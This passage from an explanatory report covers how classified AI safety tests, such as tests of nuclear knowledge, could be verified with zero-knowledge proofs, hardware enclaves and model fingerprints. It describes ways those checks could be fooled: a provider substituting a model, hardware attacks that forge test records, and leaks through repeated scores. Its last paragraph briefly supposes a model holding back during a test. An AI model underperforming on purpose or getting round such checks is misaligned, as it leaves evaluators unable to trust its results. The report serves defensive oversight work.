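where a semicolon starts a new row. Instead of repeating the multiplication, a checker picks two random numbers, say 1 and 5, and multiplies B by them to get (2, 16). Multiplying A by that result gives (34, 70). Multiplying C directly by 1 and 5 also gives (34, 70), so the claim passes. If the developer had changed the 12 to 13, the last number would have been 75 and the check would have failed.

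The check saves work only for larger tables. For two tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, the usual method takes a billion multiplications and the check takes three million. If the checker draws the random numbers from a large enough range, a false answer has almost no chance of passing. In a zero-knowledge proof, commitments hide the weights, and the checker confirms that sums like these agree without seeing the numbers in them.

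*Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) used short proofs of this kind to show that models with private weights had reached stated scores. The main obstacle was the computation needed for large language models. *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025) reduced the work of proving a multiplication and kept each proof the same size regardless of the model's depth. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) still described the computation required by existing proof systems as prohibitive.

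Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (November 2026) presented FlashProve, a prototype that lets a provider prove which model generated a response. Razzaq (2026), in *Anthropic Releases FlashProve*, reported that it handled Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, at 110 tokens a second on a single H100. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, puts its overhead at 70 to 95 times. MoE (mixture-of-experts) models use only some of their parameters for each token, so they take less computation to run and to prove than other models of the same size.

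That overhead is manageable for a test, though it would be too great for every conversation with a popular chatbot. A model that answers 200 questions ten times each, at 1,000 tokens per answer, produces 2 million tokens. At FlashProve's speed, one GPU could prove them in about five hours. If the model reasoned for 50,000 tokens per answer, the proofs would take about ten days on one GPU, or a few hours on a hundred.

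The demonstrations so far differ a good deal in what they tested and how they measured the cost:

| Demonstration | Model | Method | Time or cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined's trial, 2024 | GPT-2 | Enclave with a GPU | 28 minutes, nearly all for people to agree |
| Schnabl and colleagues, 2025 | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters | Enclave without a GPU | 1.84 tokens a second; $5.80 per 100,000 tokens |
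| Google's pilots, 2026 | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Enclave with a GPU | Less than 5% extra computing |
| FlashProve, 2026 | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion parameters | Zero-knowledge proof | 110 tokens a second; 70 to 95 times overhead |

Zero-knowledge proofs have a serious drawback for classified tests, because whoever makes the proof needs both the weights and the questions. South and colleagues didn't face this problem because they proved scores on public questions. If Anthropic made the proof, it would have to read NNSA's questions, and if NNSA made it, it would need Anthropic's weights. An enclave avoids this, so it is better for running the test. A zero-knowledge proof is more useful afterward, for showing that the model Anthropic sells is the one NNSA tested.

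### Is it the same model?

Tang (2026), in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together*, complains that outsiders cannot confirm that they are using the system an auditor inspected. A provider could save money by substituting a cheaper or more compressed model, or by returning a stored answer. *NANOZK*, a paper on another proof system, says users cannot detect any of these.

Schnabl and colleagues would solve this by running the public service in an enclave too. The enclave compares the model's fingerprint with the one in the audit log and stops if they differ, and every reply comes with a signed record. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without changing its weights, by rewriting its standing instructions (the system prompt) or switching off a filter, so fingerprinting the weights is not enough. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes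 a Microsoft service that publishes which versions of the model, software and system prompt it has approved.

A provider could also use zero-knowledge proofs for random spot checks. It would commit to its replies as it sent them, and users or an auditor would later demand proofs for a few. The provider must not know in advance which replies it will have to prove. At FlashProve's overhead, proving one in every 1,000 replies would add 7% to 10% to the cost of running the model, if the replies were of similar length. If 300 randomly chosen replies all had valid proofs, the rule of three would put the share of substituted replies below about 1%.

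For a test of dangerous knowledge, however, the fingerprints should differ, because testers need a version of the model without the refusals built into the public one. Somebody therefore has to show that one version came from the other. In the prototype, the enclave signed a record that it had made the compressed model from the original, and Schnabl and colleagues suggest that the same step could cover further training. A developer could take the model it planned to release, train it in an enclave to stop refusing, and publish the fingerprints of both versions. For a frontier model, this would take far more computing than anyone has demonstrated in an enclave, so a reviewer with access to the training records may have to vouch for the connection instead.

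### Can a score give away a secret?

A zero-knowledge proof hides everything except the statement it proves, but sometimes that statement itself reveals too much. A single score reveals very little compared with the answer key. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most log₂(101), or about 6.7, bits of information, and a result of "above" or "below" a threshold carries at most one bit, while the answer key to 200 questions with four choices each contains 400 bits.

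Repeated scores are more dangerous. If a developer's model scores 55 and a copy trained without texts on metallurgy scores 41, the developer learns that the government's questions depend heavily on metallurgy. It could work out much of what the test covers by submitting copies that each lacked a different subject. Even if NNSA published only whether a model was above or below the limit, outsiders could narrow down the limit over time by comparing the publicly known abilities of models that passed and failed. NNSA could slow both kinds of leak by allowing one scored run per release and changing some questions each year.

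The model's answers are the larger risk. Even a model that passes may have written a few correct and dangerous paragraphs, so the enclave should encrypt the answers so that only NNSA can read them. The developer would get the result and whatever guidance NNSA could safely give.

### Can the hardware be trusted?

Researchers have repeatedly broken the security of enclaves. Schnabl and colleagues list attacks that infer secrets from side effects such as timing, interfere with the enclave, or feed the processor false information about its own memory. In October 2025, academic researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that reads the traffic between a server's processor and its memory with less than $1,000 of equipment. They recovered keys used to sign attestations on Intel's TDX, the processor technology that Google later used in its pilot. Someone with such a key could sign a record of a test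 that never happened.

TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine, so where the machine is kept matters as much as which chip it uses. A developer that hosts the enclave could attack the hardware and read the questions, while NNSA could try to steal the weights if it were the host. For nuclear questions, NNSA would presumably insist on a government site, as it did when it tested Claude in a top secret environment in 2024. The developer's cleared staff could then watch the machine to make sure nobody opened it.

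Using two different makes of chip would make a false result harder to produce but a leak more likely. If each make has an independent 5% chance of being broken, an attacker can falsify both records with a probability of only 0.25%. But since both enclaves hold the secrets, the chance that at least one leaks them is

1 − 0.95² ≈ 0.098,

or nearly 10%. A safer check on the result is recomputation, one of the methods in *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), FAR.AI's summary of a research meeting in May. Cleared staff would rerun a random part of the test on the same guarded site, with the same weights and questions, and compare the answers. They would have to fix the random choices that models normally make when they write, and allow for small differences between chips.

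### A procedure for one classified test

NNSA, a developer and a cleared reviewer could combine these tools for a nuclear test as follows.

1. **Commit.** Before the test, NNSA logs a fingerprint of the file with the questions, grading rules, permitted elicitation and pass mark. The developer logs fingerprints of the version without refusals and the version it plans to release. This proves to everyone, including the public, that any later change would be detectable. The reviewer reads NNSA's file and confirms in public that it matches the fingerprint and follows the method that a committee has examined.

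2. **Run.** The two sides start an enclave at a guarded government site and check its signed software. The enclave will not begin unless the model and the test match the log. It then signs a record with fingerprints of the model, the test and the answers. This proves to NNSA that it tested the model the developer declared, and to the developer that its weights stayed inside, as long as the hardware is sound. A member of the public can check the signature but has to trust the chip manufacturer and the guards.

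3. **Grade.** NNSA's experts mark the answers under the rules they committed to. The reviewer checks that every run in the log has a result, so that nobody has quietly dropped a bad one, and regrades a random sample. The reviewer then signs a public statement that the model was above or below the limit, with any disagreement. This proves the grading to the reviewer, while the developer and the public have to rely on the reviewer's competence and independence.

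4. **Release.** The developer shows that the model on sale has the fingerprint it logged, either by running the service in an enclave or by answering random demands for proofs. An embedded evaluator checks how the developer derived the tested version from it and whether the filters are running. The proofs convince users directly that they are getting the declared model, but for the rest they depend on the evaluator.

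If somebody later got working nuclear advice from the released model, investigators could compare the model's fingerprint with the one in the log. A mismatch would mean the developer had released a different model from the one tested. If the fingerprints matched, a cleared reviewer could look for the same advice in the stored answers. If it was there, that would suggest a grading mistake or a limit set too high. If it was missing, the likely causes would be a question nobody thought to ask, weak elicitation, or a model that held back during the test. No signature could have revealed any of these in advance.
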